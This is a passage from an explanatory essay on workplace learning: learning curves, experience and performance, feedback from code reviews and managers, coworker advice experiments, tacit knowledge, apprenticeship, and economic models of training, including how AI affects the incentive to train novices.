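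Averages also hide variation, so a single number of years for "learning to teach" would describe few teachers. Kraft and Papay (2014), in *Can Professional Environments in Schools Promote Teacher Development?*, found that teachers differ widely in how much they improve with experience, and that the average improvement differs between schools.

### The times compared

The table covers several levels of proficiency, from partial improvement to no further gain, so a longer time in one row does not by itself mean that the job is harder.

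| Job | Measure | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueberry picking | Chance of reaching the daily target up by 80% | 10 days | Graff Zivin and colleagues |
| Telecommunications assembly | 82.5% of an experienced worker's expected output | 3 to 4 months for almost everyone | Weiss |
| Telecommunications assembly | No visible further gain in output | About 6 months | Weiss |
| Windshield installation | Output 53% above the starting level | 1 year | Shaw and Lazear |
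| Health insurance claims processing | End of trainee status | Up to 1 year | Wenger |
| Insurance sales | Half of the total improvement in sales | About 1 year | Jovanovic and Nyarko |
| Unskilled manual work | No meaningful further gain, by managers' estimate | 1.5 years on average | Caplin and colleagues |
| Office work and customer service | The same | 1.8 years on average | Caplin and colleagues |
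| Skilled manual work | The same | 2.3 years on average | Caplin and colleagues |
| Work requiring a high level of knowledge | The same | 2.9 years on average | Caplin and colleagues |
| Reaching the heart's arteries through the hand | No further gain in success rate | About 75 cases | *Learning curve of distal transradial access for coronary intervention* |
| The same procedure | No further gain in speed | About 100 cases | The same |
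| School teaching | Pupils' test results, still improving | More than 5 years | Papay and Kraft |

Weiss's data on assembly workers and the Danish managers' estimates conflict less than the table suggests. A manager at one of Weiss's plants who saw workers stop improving after six months would have had to answer "one year" in the Danish survey. The longer times are harder to verify, because nobody has recorded the output of such a wide range of skilled workers for three or five years. But they fit the mathematical point that a job made up of many tasks takes longer to learn.

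### How well experience predicts performance

Workers with more experience tend to perform better, but the connection is weaker than you might expect from how much people learn in their first months and years.

Quiñones, Ford and Teachout (2001) combined 44 results from earlier research, covering 25,911 people, in *The Relationship Between Work Experience and Job Performance*, a review first published in 1995. After correcting for sampling error and imprecise measures of performance, they estimated a correlation of 0.27 between experience and performance, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no straight-line relationship. On that estimate, differences in experience would account for about 7 per cent of the variation in performance.

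The correlation depends heavily on how researchers measure experience. It rose to 0.43 when they counted amounts, such as how many times someone had performed a task, and it was 0.41 for experience of specific tasks. Measures of time had weaker correlations. This fits earlier work, including research on US Air Force recruits, which showed that people with equal time in a job may have done very different numbers and kinds of tasks. In two years at a repair shop, for example, one mechanic might rebuild 20 engines and another 200.

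The correlation also depended on how performance was measured. It was 0.39 with hard measures such as work samples, where people do part of the job under test conditions, but only 0.24 with softer ones such as supervisors' ratings. Quiñones and colleagues, quoted in Econlib's *Work Experience and Job Performance*, suggested that this may be because supervisors judge people against what they expect of someone with that much experience, and so give a poorly performing newcomer the same rating as an average veteran.

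Experience seems to improve job performance largely by increasing what people know about the job. *Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge, Work Sample Performance* (Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge, 1986) analysed four studies with 1,474 people in total, using path analysis, which estimates how much of the connection between two things runs through a third. Experience had a substantial effect on job knowledge, and job knowledge had the strongest effect on work sample performance. The direct effect of experience on work sample performance was smaller. General mental ability showed a similar pattern, with effects of similar size.

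These results apply to jobs of medium complexity in which workers' experience varies widely and averages two or three years. Path analysis also depends on the researcher's assumptions about what causes what. For example, it cannot rule out that people who do the work well get more chances to learn about it.

Correlations are much lower for experience gained before joining an employer. *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) combined 81 independent samples. Prehire experience had a correlation of 0.06 with job performance, 0.11 with performance in training, and 0.00 with whether people later left. Counting only experience in relevant tasks, jobs or occupations raised the correlation with job performance only to 0.07.

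This does not necessarily contradict the Danish managers, who thought relevant experience could save years. Experience that saves a new hire six months gives her an advantage only until less experienced colleagues catch up. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that earlier experience predicts performance somewhat better when people have just started, although few studies had tested this.

Hiring can also weaken the correlation by hiding some of the benefit of experience. Employers who hire someone with little experience have usually seen some other strength, such as ability or enthusiasm, so the less experienced people who get the job tend to be better in other ways. A correlation near zero among employees therefore does not show that they learned nothing from their experience, although it still suggests that years worked is a poor way to sort applicants.

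### Are new employees a net cost for six months?

People who hire often say that a new employee is not net productive for the first six months. A direct test would need three records for the same new hires: the value of their output, their full cost, and the time colleagues spent helping them. None of the researchers above had all three, so the evidence is indirect.

Caplin and colleagues come closest to comparing output with pay across many jobs. They estimated a model in which productivity grows at a steady rate until it reaches its maximum, and pay and productivity balance over the whole period of employment. They measured both as shares of their highest levels. On this scale, a new hire's pay starts about 7 per cent above her productivity, which then grows by 8 to 12 per cent a year.

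A new hire can still produce more than she is paid, because the 7 per cent compares two shares, not two amounts of money. Suppose a fully experienced employee's output is worth V and her top pay is W. If a newcomer starts at a share p of full productivity, her output is worth pV and her pay is 1.07pW. She therefore covers her pay from the first day if an experienced employee's output is worth at least 7 per cent more than that employee is paid. Many employers presumably need a margin of that size anyway to pay for premises and equipment. The employer also pays for the time colleagues spend on the newcomer, which could easily make the first weeks a loss.

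The true gap could also be larger than 7 per cent, which is the lowest figure that fits the managers' answers about pay. The model's assumption of steady growth is also questionable. In three of Weiss's four groups, the typical worker improved more between the first and second months than the model allows in a whole year. If most jobs begin with such fast improvement, newcomers start further behind than the model implies and also catch up sooner.

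For the factory work that Weiss studied, six months looks too long for a beginner to remain a net cost. Almost everyone reached 82.5 per cent of an experienced worker's output by the third or fourth month, and a beginner on a piece rate is paid less when she produces less. She still takes up a bench and an instructor's time, but she would be a net cost for half a year only if the profit margin were very thin or she needed a lot of supervision. The answer is less clear for windshield installers. If output rises by 53 per cent in a year, a beginner starts at about 65 per cent of the level she reaches by the end of it, so an employer who pays her a full wage from the start could lose money on her for some months.

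The claim is more believable for insurance sales, because the agents in Jovanovic and Nyarko's data sold almost nothing in their first quarter. An agent on a fixed salary would almost certainly cost more than she brought in for the first three months, and quite possibly for six. If the employer pays only commission, the agent bears most of that loss.

This could also be true of Wenger's claims processors, since trainees had low quotas and needed a lot of checking and help, but Wenger did not calculate what this cost the company.

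There is little reason to expect a turning point at six months in jobs that take several years to learn. For the jobs in the Danish survey that take longest to learn, the model implies that a beginner starts at about 64 per cent of maximum productivity and gains about 4 per cent in her first half-year. If her work covers her cost by then, this will mostly be because it is valuable even at a beginner's level, or because she no longer needs much help.

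Turnover adds to what employers lose on new employees. The employee in the opening example covers her monthly cost from month five, but if she quits at the end of month six, her employer has still lost 150 on her. Colleagues who stay have to earn that back, as well as what the employer lost on them early on.

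## What feedback from managers, coworkers and results contains

Much of what an employer spends on a new employee is her colleagues' time, and a good part of that goes to telling her what she got wrong. People in ordinary jobs need this help because, unlike Jovanovic and Nyarko's ideal learner, they aren't shown the best action after every attempt. An insurance agent who loses a sale may never find out whether the price, the pitch or the customer's mood was to blame.

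Feedback at work can come from a manager, a coworker or the results of the work, such as sales figures and complaints. It varies in frequency and delay, with some arriving within seconds and some only at the annual review. It usually contains a verdict, a correction, a reason or a standard to aim at. A standard describes good work in general without judging any particular piece of it. Examples are a daily quota and the rubric a school principal uses to score lessons.

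Results mostly show whether the work succeeded. They are hard to dispute but often come late. Explanations of why it succeeded or failed nearly always come from people, who often leave them out, as Alinsu's technicians did. A standard alone is of limited use because a beginner may not be able to tell how her work falls short of it.

### One code change and its signals

Suppose a junior software engineer at a large online retailer has to change how the website displays delivery dates. The task is invented, but the retailer is a real company whose engineers Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais studied from 2019 to 2024. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2026) describes how those engineers work.

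She writes the change on a "branch", which keeps her draft apart from the live code. Her first feedback comes from the computer, when the program crashes or an automatic test fails. Her team also meets every day for ten to fifteen minutes, standing up to keep it short, and there she can mention a problem or ask someone to look at her code.

She can't add the change to the live code until colleagues have reviewed it. Usually one reviewer is from her team and another has relevant experience from elsewhere, such as knowing that part of the code. One of them might write, "Customers abroad will see the wrong day. Convert to local time here, because the warehouse sends everything in UTC." This comment contains a verdict, a correction and a reason, and is about as long as the firm's average of 16 words. It also reminds her that the goal is for customers to see the right day. She can reply with a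 question, revise the code and ask for another look.

After release, the change produces more signals, most of them less informative. If it causes an emergency, engineers quickly restore the previous version. Months later somebody may delete a file she added, perhaps because the code was a mess or because the company dropped the feature. The table lists the whole sequence. The frequencies for reviews, reversals and deletions are the firm's averages, and the other frequencies and the timings are illustrative.

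| Signal | Source | Delay | Frequency | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed automatic test | Computer | Minutes | Many times a day | Verdict, sometimes with the location of the fault |
| Answer at the daily meeting | Teammates | Up to a day | When she asks | Correction or advice |
| Review comments | Usually two colleagues | Hours or days | 6.5 per change | Correction, with a reason in about half |
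| Emergency reversal | The live website | Soon after release | 3.5% of changes | Verdict |
| Deletion of a new file | Later engineers | Up to six months | 15% of changes | Ambiguous verdict |
| Pay review | Employer | Months | Once a year | Verdict relative to teammates |

The figure of "about half" comes from ratings by outside software engineers, whom Emanuel and colleagues hired to judge a random sample of 5,377 comments. The engineers rated 76 per cent of the comments as helpful and 60 per cent as specific enough to act on. They thought 52 per cent would probably change the code, and judged that 51 per cent explained the reasoning. One manager at the firm said that senior staff are asked to include their reasons so that the code's author can learn from the review.

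### What feedback costs the person who gives it

Before the pandemic, some of the retailer's teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. Whether a team was split often depended on whether a desk near it was free when someone joined. While the offices were open, engineers on one-building teams received 23.9 per cent more comments on each change than those on split teams. After everyone began working from home in 2020, the difference shrank to 7.1 per cent. Allowing for fixed differences between individual engineers, Emanuel and colleagues estimate that losing proximity to teammates reduced feedback by 18.3 per cent, or 1.47 comments per change.

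Comments from people outside the team showed no such drop, so it is unlikely that the one-building teams simply moved to projects that needed less review.

Reviewers wrote all these comments online and could have done so from anywhere. But engineers who sat together asked 48 per cent more follow-up questions in the written reviews, and about half the effect of proximity came through such exchanges. Two engineers in the same building exchanged 14.5 per cent less feedback if even one member of their team worked in the other building, probably because the whole team then met by video.

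Engineers with the most to learn lost the most feedback when the offices closed. Among engineers new to the firm, those from one-building teams lost 2.03 more comments per change than those from split teams. For young engineers the difference was 2.47. It was 3.71 for women and 1.01 for men, partly because women who no longer sat near their teammates asked fewer people for feedback. Emanuel and colleagues detected no effect among engineers who were neither young nor new to the firm.

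It is harder to show that the extra comments made anyone a better engineer. The data on code quality start only in December 2020. When the firm later called people back to the office three days a week, engineers whose teammates worked at the same site became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug than those with distant teammates. For engineers new to the firm, the difference was 2.7 points. Some of this difference may only reflect reviewers catching more mistakes before release.

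Better evidence of learning comes from the period when everyone worked at home and received similar amounts of feedback. Engineers who had previously sat with their whole team were 3.09 percentage points less likely to introduce a bug, and the longer they had sat together, the better their code was. But this compares different people, and the gap is almost as large as the firm's average bug rate of 3.5 per cent, so a few extra comments are unlikely to explain all of it.

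Senior engineers who gave this help got less of their own coding done. While the offices were open, those on one-building teams made 0.76 fewer changes a month to the main code base than those on split teams. The average engineer made about two a month. After the offices closed, senior engineers from one-building teams gained 0.58 changes a month relative to those from split teams. A gap opened again under the three-day rule, mainly among experienced engineers. When Emanuel and colleagues presented these results at the firm, one senior engineer called them "a punch in the gut". She had felt more productive at home and had worried that this was because she was mentoring less.

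Typing the comments can't account for a loss of this size. An engineer who makes two changes a month and gets 1.47 extra comments on each receives about three more comments a month, or roughly 50 words. Even if senior engineers write most of these comments, the typing takes minutes. Their time must go mainly into reading code more carefully, having unrecorded conversations, or dealing with distractions in an open-plan office. Distraction is probably not the main cause, since junior engineers in the same offices wrote no less than juniors on split teams.

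Senior engineers get little direct reward for this work. The firm doesn't pay for long comments, because people could easily collect the money for superficial ones. The firm also loses some of its investment when engineers leave. During the closure, 1.2 per cent of the engineers from one-building teams left for better jobs each month, against 0.9 per cent of similar engineers from split teams.

### When feedback makes performance worse

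Extra feedback seems to have helped the retailer's engineers, but it does not always help. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, combined 607 measured effects based on 23,663 observations. They counted any information that people receive about their performance as feedback, whether a bare score or detailed advice.

On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations. An average performer who improved by that much would then do better than about 66 per cent of the people who got no feedback. But in more than a third of cases, feedback made performance worse. If the effects followed a bell curve, that would imply a standard deviation of about 1, more than twice the average effect, so the average is a poor predictor of how any particular piece of feedback will affect performance.

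Small samples produce some negative results by chance, but Kluger and DeNisi concluded that neither chance nor the difference between favourable and unfavourable feedback could explain the cases where feedback did harm.

They proposed that feedback becomes less effective as it directs a person's attention away from the task and towards herself. At the lowest of three levels of attention, she focuses on the details of how to do the task. At the next, she focuses on the gap between her performance and the goal, and on whether she should try harder. At the highest, she thinks about herself, including how able she is and what others think of her.

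A reviewer who tells an engineer that her code will fail on an empty order makes her think about empty orders. If he adds that a competent engineer would have noticed, the correction is the same, but she may start to wonder whether she is competent. Praise can have a similar effect if it makes her think about her reputation, which would help explain why favourable feedback isn't reliably better. Kluger and DeNisi called the theory preliminary and tested it by comparing studies that differed in many other ways, which is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only the focus of attention.

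Later work has not made the effects of feedback much more predictable. In a shorter article, *Feedback Interventions*, Kluger and DeNisi called feedback a "double-edged sword". A research review by CEBMa, a centre for evidence-based management, cites John Hattie's summary of 23 meta-analyses, which found a larger average effect of 0.73. It also reports that several meta-analyses found highly variable effects: feedback improved performance in some situations but not in others.

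### What a good manager adds

A manager can explain a mistake, but she can also encourage or threaten people, so a team that does better under her may not have learned anything.

*The Value of Bosses* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2012) measured the combined effect of what bosses do on workers' output at a very large service company where computers timed every transaction. The data cover 23,878 workers and 1,940 bosses from 2006 to 2010. Workers changed bosses three or four times a year, so the study could compare the same person's output under different bosses. The bosses mainly taught and motivated workers, and generally did not hire them or assign their tasks.

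A team of nine handled about 12 more transactions an hour under a boss at the 90th percentile of quality than under one at the 10th. That is a gain of roughly 13 per cent per worker, and slightly more than an additional worker would have contributed. The effect of boss quality differed somewhat between strong and weak workers, but this mattered little for total output.

About 35 per cent of the difference between bosses persisted for six months and 26 per cent for a year. Lazear and colleagues had no evidence on how the bosses achieved their results, so they declined to attribute the lasting part to teaching and the rest to motivation. Their figures could understate how much of the benefit of teaching lasts. If every boss taught the same basics equally well, that benefit would not appear as a difference between bosses. The company also kept introducing new products and processes, so some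 of what people had learned probably went out of date.

Evidence from clothing factories is more directly about learning. *Managerial Quality and Productivity Dynamics* (Adhvaryu, Nyshadham and Tamayo, 2019) followed 120 production lines and their 153 supervisors at six factories in Bengaluru, India, for two years. It measured each line's efficiency, which is its output as a share of a daily target adjusted for the garment's complexity. For example, a line of 60 people making a garment that should take one person 30 minutes has a target of 960 garments in an eight-hour day. If it finishes 600, its efficiency is 62.5 per cent.

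Production lines began a new garment at about 40 per cent efficiency and reached about 60 per cent by the end of the run, with most of the improvement in the first ten days. The researchers surveyed the supervisors and estimated how learning curves differed between their lines. Supervisors' attention, autonomy and longer tenure in the role were important for both a line's initial efficiency and how fast it improved. Their cognitive skills mattered mostly for initial efficiency.

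Some of this learning lasted until the next time the line made the same garment. A day of practice from an earlier run was worth about half as much as a day in the current one, and the benefit halved again after about three and a half working weeks away from that garment. These figures measure how well lines retained their skill, not how long a good supervisor's influence lasted after she left.

The study was observational, so the factories may have given attentive supervisors better workers or easier conditions. It also surveyed supervisors about their habits but did not record what they told their workers. The results fit the idea that a supervisor who notices problems helps a line learn faster, but they don't show how much of that help is feedback.

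### Experiments with coworkers

Experiments give clearer evidence about help from coworkers. *Workplace Knowledge Flows* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment at a company whose agents sell television, phone and internet services to people who call in. Agents received calls at random, so nobody got systematically better customers, but an agent at the 75th percentile still brought in about 48 per cent more revenue per call than one at the 25th. Managers and agents thought part of the difference came from knowing how to sell, including when to ask about a customer's needs and which products to bundle.

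In the summer of 2017 the researchers divided 653 agents into four groups, keeping everyone under the same sales manager together, and gave each agent a randomly chosen partner. In one group, partners met early in the week to fill in worksheets. Each agent described his hardest call and how he could have handled it better, then wrote down his partner's advice. Pairs who completed the worksheets could meet again over a free lunch. A second group had no meetings, but pairs could earn rewards by raising their joint revenue per call. A third had both the meetings and the rewards. The fourth was a control group, whose agents saw the pairs' results on display but had no meetings or rewards.

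Over the four weeks, revenue per call rose by 24 per cent in the meetings group and 13 per cent in the rewards group, relative to the controls. Twenty weeks after the experiment ended, both groups that had held meetings still sold 18 to 21 per cent more than the controls, while the group with only rewards was no longer distinguishable from them. The published version of *Workplace Knowledge Flows* gives a more cautious figure for the average gain from meetings, more than 15 per cent, and also reports that it lasted at least twenty weeks. Apparently the meetings taught people something they could keep using, while the rewards made them try harder for a month.

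The worksheets contain some clues about what that was. Between 72 and 82 per cent included specific advice, for instance on pitching a bundle of products or dealing with a failed credit check. Others contained only encouragement, such as "stay positive". Agents with specific advice on their worksheets had the largest lasting gains. Kluger and DeNisi's theory would predict this, but keen agents may also have been more likely both to write advice down and to follow it.

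Agents hadn't asked for this valuable advice before the meetings, even though they told the researchers that they knew who the best sellers were and believed that help from them would raise their own pay. One agent said that an "intimidation factor" had kept her from asking, and that the meetings gave her an excuse. Sitting together may have given the retailer's junior engineers a similar excuse.

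The sales experiment also suggests that helping need not reduce the helper's own output much. Weak sellers gained most when they had a strong partner, and the strong partners' sales held steady. A few scheduled conversations a week may disrupt an expert's work less than being available all day, but phone sales and programming are such different jobs that this comparison is only suggestive.

Teachers mostly work alone in their classrooms, which makes it harder to learn from coworkers. In Tennessee, principals and their deputies watch lessons and score each teacher on 19 skills, such as asking questions and managing pupils' behaviour. In *Learning Job Skills from Colleagues at Work*, Papay, Taylor and colleagues (2020) used these scores at 14 schools to pair teachers who were weak in certain skills with colleagues at the same school who were strong in them. They then chose at random which schools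 would ask the pairs to work together.

Pupils of the weaker teachers at those schools scored 0.12 standard deviations higher on mathematics and reading tests. That is roughly the difference between a novice and a teacher with five to ten years of experience, according to a World Economic Forum article (2016). The improvement lasted into the following school year and may have grown. The stronger partners' pupils did no worse.

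Weaker teachers improved more when their partner's strengths covered more of their own weaknesses, but not when their partner's pupils generally made more progress. Their scores for classroom teaching rose more in the skills where they were weak and their partner was strong than in other skills. This suggests that they learned from help with particular weaknesses, through advice or by watching their partner teach, rather than merely being inspired by an impressive colleague.

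The study included just 14 schools, so many of these results are only marginally significant. Papay and colleagues also estimate that only about half the variation in the principals' scores reflects real differences in skill, so some pairs were probably poor matches, which would have made the programme less effective. Eric Taylor, one of the researchers, has warned that pairing might add less in workplaces where people already learn from one another.

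Chicago Policy Review's *A Case for Evaluating Teachers* (2012) describes a formal evaluation programme in Cincinnati's schools. Teachers had four classroom visits a year, three of them unannounced, and received detailed feedback. The evaluators included former top teachers trained for the role. A teacher could lose her contract after a bad evaluation or be promoted after an excellent one, so she had reasons to make an effort as well as a chance to learn.

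To distinguish learning from a temporary effort to impress evaluators, Taylor and Tyler's *The Effect of Evaluation on Teacher Performance* compared the test results of each teacher's pupils before, during and after the evaluation year. Teachers were more effective in the years afterwards, when the evaluation could no longer directly reward extra effort, and the weakest teachers improved most. An earlier version, *The Effect of Evaluation on Performance* (2011), also found an improvement during the evaluation year, but estimated it less precisely. The lasting gain is more consistent with learning than with temporary effort.

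Education Next's *Teacher Evaluations Found to Improve Midcareer Effectiveness* points out that these teachers had been in the job for 8 to 17 years before anyone evaluated them rigorously. They had been getting feedback from test results and pupils' facial expressions all that time, but an observer could still help them improve.

### Few signals, with reasons attached

People seem to learn when someone who knows what the work is for makes a small number of comments on particular mistakes, often giving reasons. Part of this description is based on measurements and part on inference.

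The retailer's records show that written feedback can be scarce. An engineer there makes about two changes a month to the main code base and gets 6.5 comments on each, which adds up to about 156 comments a year, or some 2,500 words. She also writes code elsewhere, and later data covering all the firm's code imply about eight changes a month. If reviewers commented on every change at the same rate, she would still receive only about 10,000 words a year, which she could read in under an hour. The total amount of feedback is larger, because her colleagues also told her things in person that nobody recorded.

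Emanuel and colleagues also measured how often comments give reasons, though they relied on outsiders to judge what counts as a reason. Workers plausibly learn from these reasons. A correction alone fixes one delivery date, but an engineer who also knows that the warehouse sends times in UTC can get every other date right. This is still an inference, because none of these researchers gave some workers corrections with reasons and others the same corrections without them.

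The evidence is better for aiming feedback at particular weaknesses, because Papay and colleagues found larger gains when a teacher's partner could help with more of her weaknesses. But the study randomized only which schools took part. The number of weaknesses a partner could help with depended on who else worked at the school.

The least tested part is whether the adviser needs to know the goal of the work. In 70 per cent of the retailer's code reviews, the reviewer had been at the firm longer than the code's author. The sales agents took advice from other agents, and the teachers from people who taught or had taught. None of these studies compared such advisers with equally observant people who didn't understand what the work was meant to achieve.

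## Apprenticeship and knowledge that is hard to put into words

A code reviewer can pass on only what she notices and manages to say. Skilled workers also know things they never say, and newcomers usually learn these by working beside them.

### Why experts leave things out

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi gave the name "tacit" to knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words. "We can know more than we can tell", he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension*. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) gives the example of cycling. Someone who rides a bicycle well must in some sense know how to keep his balance, but he may have no idea, or the wrong idea, of how he does it.

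In Polanyi's explanation, the cyclist attends to the ride and merely relies on the many small movements he makes. If he concentrates on the movements instead, he rides worse or not at all. Polanyi thought expert judgement worked in much the same way. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but she has to learn to recognise the disease at the bedside, with a teacher to guide her.

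Polanyi accepted that researchers can study a skill and describe some of its movements. But a learner who has mastered each movement still has to discover how to combine them, which the teacher never tells him.

Often, though, experts leave out things they could easily put into words. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) describes managers at a business-software company who coached customer-support agents every week. The managers often just told agents to get through chats faster, and didn't mention that it would help to ask more questions at the start to find out what was wrong.

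Experts may also keep knowledge to themselves. For about 20 years, physicists at Moscow State University reported much better measurements on sapphire crystals than anyone in the West could obtain. Western physicists couldn't rule out that the crystals were special, perhaps developed for military use. The Russians apparently did nothing to clear this up, according to Harry Collins's *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001).

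Collins, a sociologist of science, calls all of this tacit knowledge, because people can pass it on by working together when nobody has written it down. In a later book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he separates things that someone could describe with enough effort from bodily skills such as balancing on a bicycle. The distinction matters because a good question may bring out what nobody thought to mention, and a reward may persuade someone to share a secret, but neither will teach a bodily skill.

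It can be hard to tell which kind of knowledge is missing. The Russians were measuring how long a crystal keeps vibrating after being set ringing, expressed as a number called Q. They reported values of up to 400 million, while Western laboratories got no higher than about 50 million. Much of the difficulty was in hanging the crystal from a thread or wire so that almost no vibration escaped.

In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian colleague then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high value for sapphire's quality factor. The Glasgow group tried 20 ways of suspending a piece of sapphire he had left with them. When they told him they had failed, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece had never been as good as he'd said. He returned in 1999 with another piece, and after a week of working together they measured a value above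 100 million. One of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, so he had clearly learned how to do it. But a poor crystal had also held the group up, and Collins attributes only part of the 20-year delay to tacit knowledge.

### Starting with the buttons

Etienne Wenger, who had studied the claims processors, developed a general account of this kind of learning with the anthropologist Jean Lave. In *Situated Learning* (1991), they argue that newcomers learn a trade by doing a small but real part of it alongside people who do all of it. They call this "legitimate peripheral participation". The participation is legitimate because the others accept that the newcomer belongs there, and peripheral because she does only some of the work.

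One of their cases comes from Monrovia, the capital of Liberia, where Lave studied Vai and Gola tailors between 1973 and 1978. Lave (1996) recalls in *Teaching, as Learning, in Practice* that about 250 masters and apprentices worked in the same alley, mostly making cheap trousers.

An apprenticeship took five years on average. Apprentices began with hand sewing, the treadle machine and pressing. Their first garments were hats and children's drawers, and they worked up to a formal suit. They learned the steps of making each garment in reverse order, starting with sewing on buttons and hemming cuffs, then sewing the pieces together, and finally cutting the cloth.

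This order has practical advantages. An apprentice who hems a pair of trousers handles a nearly finished garment and sees how it goes together. When he later sews the pieces, he learns why the cutter shaped them that way. The order also delays cutting for as long as possible, which is useful because he can unpick a crooked hem but can't undo a wrong cut.

Lave saw little deliberate teaching. Apprentices could watch masters and more advanced apprentices all day, and at least 85 per cent of those who started finished their training and went on working as tailors. Wenger's insurance class lost most of its trainees within months. The comparison is rough because the tailors were very poor and may have had fewer alternatives. Lave also had no group of tailors who had learned another way.

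Beginners don't always learn a job by being placed among experts. Lave and Wenger also describe apprentice butchers in supermarkets. A manager would typically put a new apprentice on the wrapping machine and leave him there until another apprentice arrived, which could take years. In some shops he couldn't see the experienced butchers cutting meat from where he stood. Teaching him would have taken one of them away from profitable work. Apprentices got more practice at cutting in poor neighbourhoods, where mistakes cost less. Their trade school taught them to sharpen knives, although an outside company regularly delivered sharp ones to the shops.

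### Teaching people to think aloud

An apprentice can watch a tailor sew a hem but can't watch a claims processor decide that a bill looks wrong. In *Cognitive apprenticeship*, Collins, Brown and Newman (1987) proposed a way to teach skills that can't be observed, which they developed in a 1989 book chapter. Collins, Brown and Holum (1991) describe six teaching methods in an article also called *Cognitive Apprenticeship*.

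Suppose an experienced processor is teaching a new colleague to process surgical bills. She starts with modelling, which means processing a difficult bill herself while saying aloud what she looks at and why. Then she coaches him by watching him process a bill and giving hints. If he can't yet do part of it, she does that part herself or gives him a checklist. This support is called scaffolding, and she gradually withdraws it as he improves.

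She also needs to find out how he is thinking. For articulation, she asks him to explain why he would pay one charge and refuse another. For reflection, he compares his steps with hers on the same bill. For exploration, she leaves him to find problems as well as solve them, perhaps by handing him a pile of old claims and asking which deserve a second look.

The most striking results in the 1991 article come from reading lessons for schoolchildren. The teacher and pupils took turns asking questions about a paragraph, summarising it, clearing up difficulties and predicting what would come next. In a pilot with poor readers, comprehension scores rose from 15 to 85 per cent after about twenty sessions. Six months later they had fallen to 60 per cent, but a single session brought them back to 85. The lessons combined modelling, coaching and scaffolding, and the scores don't separate their effects.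 Learning to read at school is also quite different from learning a job.

Another weakness of thinking aloud, as Polanyi's cyclist shows, is that an expert can be wrong about how she does something and will then confidently teach the wrong explanation. Learners are partly protected if they also try the work while she watches, because she may correct a mistake that she couldn't have warned them about.

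### Surgeons who no longer need a second pair of hands

Surgical training has long resembled the tailors' shop. Residents, who are doctors training in a specialty, take over more of an operation as they improve. In open surgery the surgeon needs another pair of hands, so a resident routinely gets practice. With a surgical robot, a surgeon at a console can control the instruments alone, so the resident may have little to do but watch.

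*Shadow Learning* (Beane, 2019) compared training in open and robotic surgery. Over two years, Beane watched 94 operations (478 hours) at five hospitals, then interviewed senior surgeons and trainees at 13 other leading teaching hospitals. The usual approach to training worked well in open surgery, but Beane told UC Santa Barbara that residents in robotic surgery get "ten to twenty times less practice".

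Only a small minority of residents became confident and competent with the robot. For the rest, watching experts operate evidently didn't make up for the lack of practice.

Those who succeeded had learned in ways their training programmes did not approve of. They got involved in robotic surgery as early as medical school, to the detriment of their general education. They spent hundreds of extra hours with simulators and recordings of operations. They also found chances to struggle through parts of live operations with little supervision. Beane calls this "shadow learning" and writes in an article for the American Association for Physician Leadership that people tolerate it because of its results.

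The successful residents' approach would be hard to recommend to everyone. They may have been more talented or ambitious than their peers, so an average resident who copied them might not do as well. Letting residents struggle unsupervised also presumably puts patients at greater risk, and a hospital full of early specialists would be short of generalists.

### Why an expert may teach slowly

An expert can have selfish reasons to hold back too. Teaching takes time that she could spend on her own work, and the person she trains may become a competitor. The economist Gary Becker identified a similar problem for employers. If they pay to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, a rival can hire the trained employee without having paid for the training.

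The novice often can't afford to pay for his own training, and no bank will accept what he is about to learn as security for a loan. He can instead work in exchange for the training. Luis Garicano's newsletter article *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm that charges clients 400 to 600 dollars an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. The associate learns from the work, and the fees let the firm recover the cost of training her before she can leave.

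*Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017) models this kind of bargain. The novice has no cash and can leave at any time with whatever he has learned. He has no reason to stay if the expert teaches him everything at once, but if she teaches him too slowly, he produces little for her in the meantime.

A simplified version shows how she balances the two. Let x(t) be the novice's output at time t, as a share of a fully trained worker's, and let both people discount future income at a rate r. The expert takes everything he produces until the training ends at time T. After that he works for himself at full output. If he left early, at time t, he would earn x(t) from then on. If he stays, he will earn 1, but only from time T. He therefore stays as long as

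x(t) ≤ e^(−r(T − t))

The expert teaches him as much as this condition allows, so his output grows at the rate r and reaches 1 at time T. Her profit, discounted to the start, is

T·e^(−rT)

A longer apprenticeship gives the expert more years of the novice's work, but the novice has to start from a lower level. The expert's profit is highest when T = 1/r, so the novice starts at 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of full output. He gets the knowledge needed for that level before he does any work in return, and the rest in exchange for his labour. Garicano and Rayo call this the "1/e rule".

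With a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the apprenticeship lasts ten years. The novice produces 37 per cent of full output at the start, 61 per cent after five years and 100 per cent at the end. In this version, the expert could have taught him everything on the first day, so all of the delay is artificial. The delay destroys about a quarter of the value that immediate teaching would have created. Garicano and Rayo also found that the loss grows if both people are more patient, since a patient novice will accept a longer wait.

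If real experts behave like this, the length of an apprenticeship is a poor guide to how quickly people can learn. A tailor's apprentice may spend part of his five years working in return for lessons, not because he needs that long to learn. But the model assumes that the expert controls what the novice knows. A master can't easily keep secrets from an apprentice who watches him all day, though he can still decide when the apprentice may cut cloth.

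### When AI can do the novice's work

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) adds AI to the model. Below a certain level of skill, the novice can't do anything that AI doesn't already do, so he has no useful work to offer in exchange for training. The expert has to train him past that level before his work is useful to her, and by then she has less knowledge left to exchange for it. But AI may also make fully trained people more productive, which would make training more valuable.

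In *Training in the Age of AI*, AI's effect on training depends on the ratio of a fully trained worker's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is below e, training becomes shorter, and further advances in AI could end it altogether.

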